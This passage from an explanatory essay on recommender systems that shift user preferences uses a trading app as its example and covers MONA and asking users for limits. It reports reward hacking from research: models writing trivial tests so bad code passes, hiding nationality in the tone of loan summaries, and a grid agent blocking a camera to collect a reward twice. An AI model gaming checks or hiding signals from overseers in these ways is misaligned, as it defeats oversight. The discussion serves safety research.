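Farquhar and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. They marked users' interests as delicate but left the system free to build loyalty through good recommendations. Interests drifted more slowly than with the ordinary objective, with little loss of accuracy. But they kept drifting, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the side effects of good performance are harmless, and we don't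 know whether they are for a trading app.

The broker would also need a causal model of how alerts change tastes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't identify the effects that the method relies on, so the broker would have to supplement A/B tests with assumptions. And it would have to decide what counts as delicate. It seems fair to earn a customer's loyalty with good service and unfair to earn it by forming a habit, but the two are hard to tell apart because the customer keeps coming back in both cases.

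### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A method from Google DeepMind has people do the looking ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", train a system to maximize

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward for an action and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later on. The system gets no credit for what actually happens later. It can learn a long plan only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer, so it has no incentive to learn a plan whose payoff the overseer doesn't foresee.

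The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and then bad programs that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

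In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more skeptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, without mentioning either nationality. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality. In the third setting, a simple grid world, an agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block a camera so that it could collect a reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

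These tasks are small and artificial, and none involves changing a person. But the first closely resembles the trading problem, because an early action changes the standard that later actions have to meet, much as a prompt does when it makes a customer easier to please.

A broker could apply the method by having reviewers score each kind of alert by how likely it is to serve the customer over the next few years. The system would learn from these scores and from customers' immediate responses, but never from their trading months later. In the example of calm and excited customers, a prompt to an excited customer brings in one extra trade this week. If the reviewers marked the prompt down by more than the value of one trade, the system would stop sending it. The customer's excitement would then pass, which neither a short horizon nor a path-specific objective could achieve.

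The reviewers have to judge alerts before seeing the results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a separate, frozen copy of the loan model, the hidden signals about nationality came back. A broker that updated its reviewers' scores with quarterly revenue would probably bring back the incentive to cultivate traders in the same way. Asking the reviewers to predict revenue would do so more directly. Under MONA, the reviewers decide which preferences to serve, and a broker chooses and pays its own reviewers.

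The method doesn't help with harm done in a single step, such as an alert that frightens someone into selling or a chatbot reply that flatters them. It also leaves the system with an incentive to make its actions look good to the reviewers. And it can reduce performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that the reviewers fail to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of 2025, for which they advised better monitoring first. They intended it for much more capable systems whose plans people might not be able to follow.

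### Asking people at calm moments

While customers aren't trading, a broker could also ask them what they want. On a weekend, when the markets are closed, it could ask the saver how often she would like to trade, how much she could stand to lose, and whether she wants an app that makes her keener on trading. The alert system would then have to stay within the limits she set. If she asked for looser limits during a trading day, they could take effect the next morning. Most people in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues chose to set limits, which had a similar delay.

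Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could also show people what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. Someone who has watched a few 1970s musicals could say whether she really likes them or whether the system should treat them as an anomaly. A broker's app could tell a customer that it has started sending her more alerts about volatile stocks because she often trades after receiving them, and ask whether she wants that to continue. Many customers might say no if they were shown a pattern like this that they hadn't noticed.

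The answers will be imperfect, since people misjudge themselves, the wording of a question affects what they say, and a customer may agree to anything that gets her to the next screen. Deciding how long an answer should last is a bigger problem. If the saver's first answers bound the app forever, she could never take up a hobby she had come to love. If the app asked again every month while prompting her every day, the prompts could gradually shift her answers toward those that suit the broker.

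A sensible compromise would be to ask the customer again once a year, after a month with the alerts switched off. Habits can last longer than a month, so this wouldn't remove all of the app's influence, but she would at least be answering without a recent alert. The broker would lose whatever trades a month of alerts would have produced. For the customer this would be a small inconvenience, because she could still look up prices and trade whenever she wanted.
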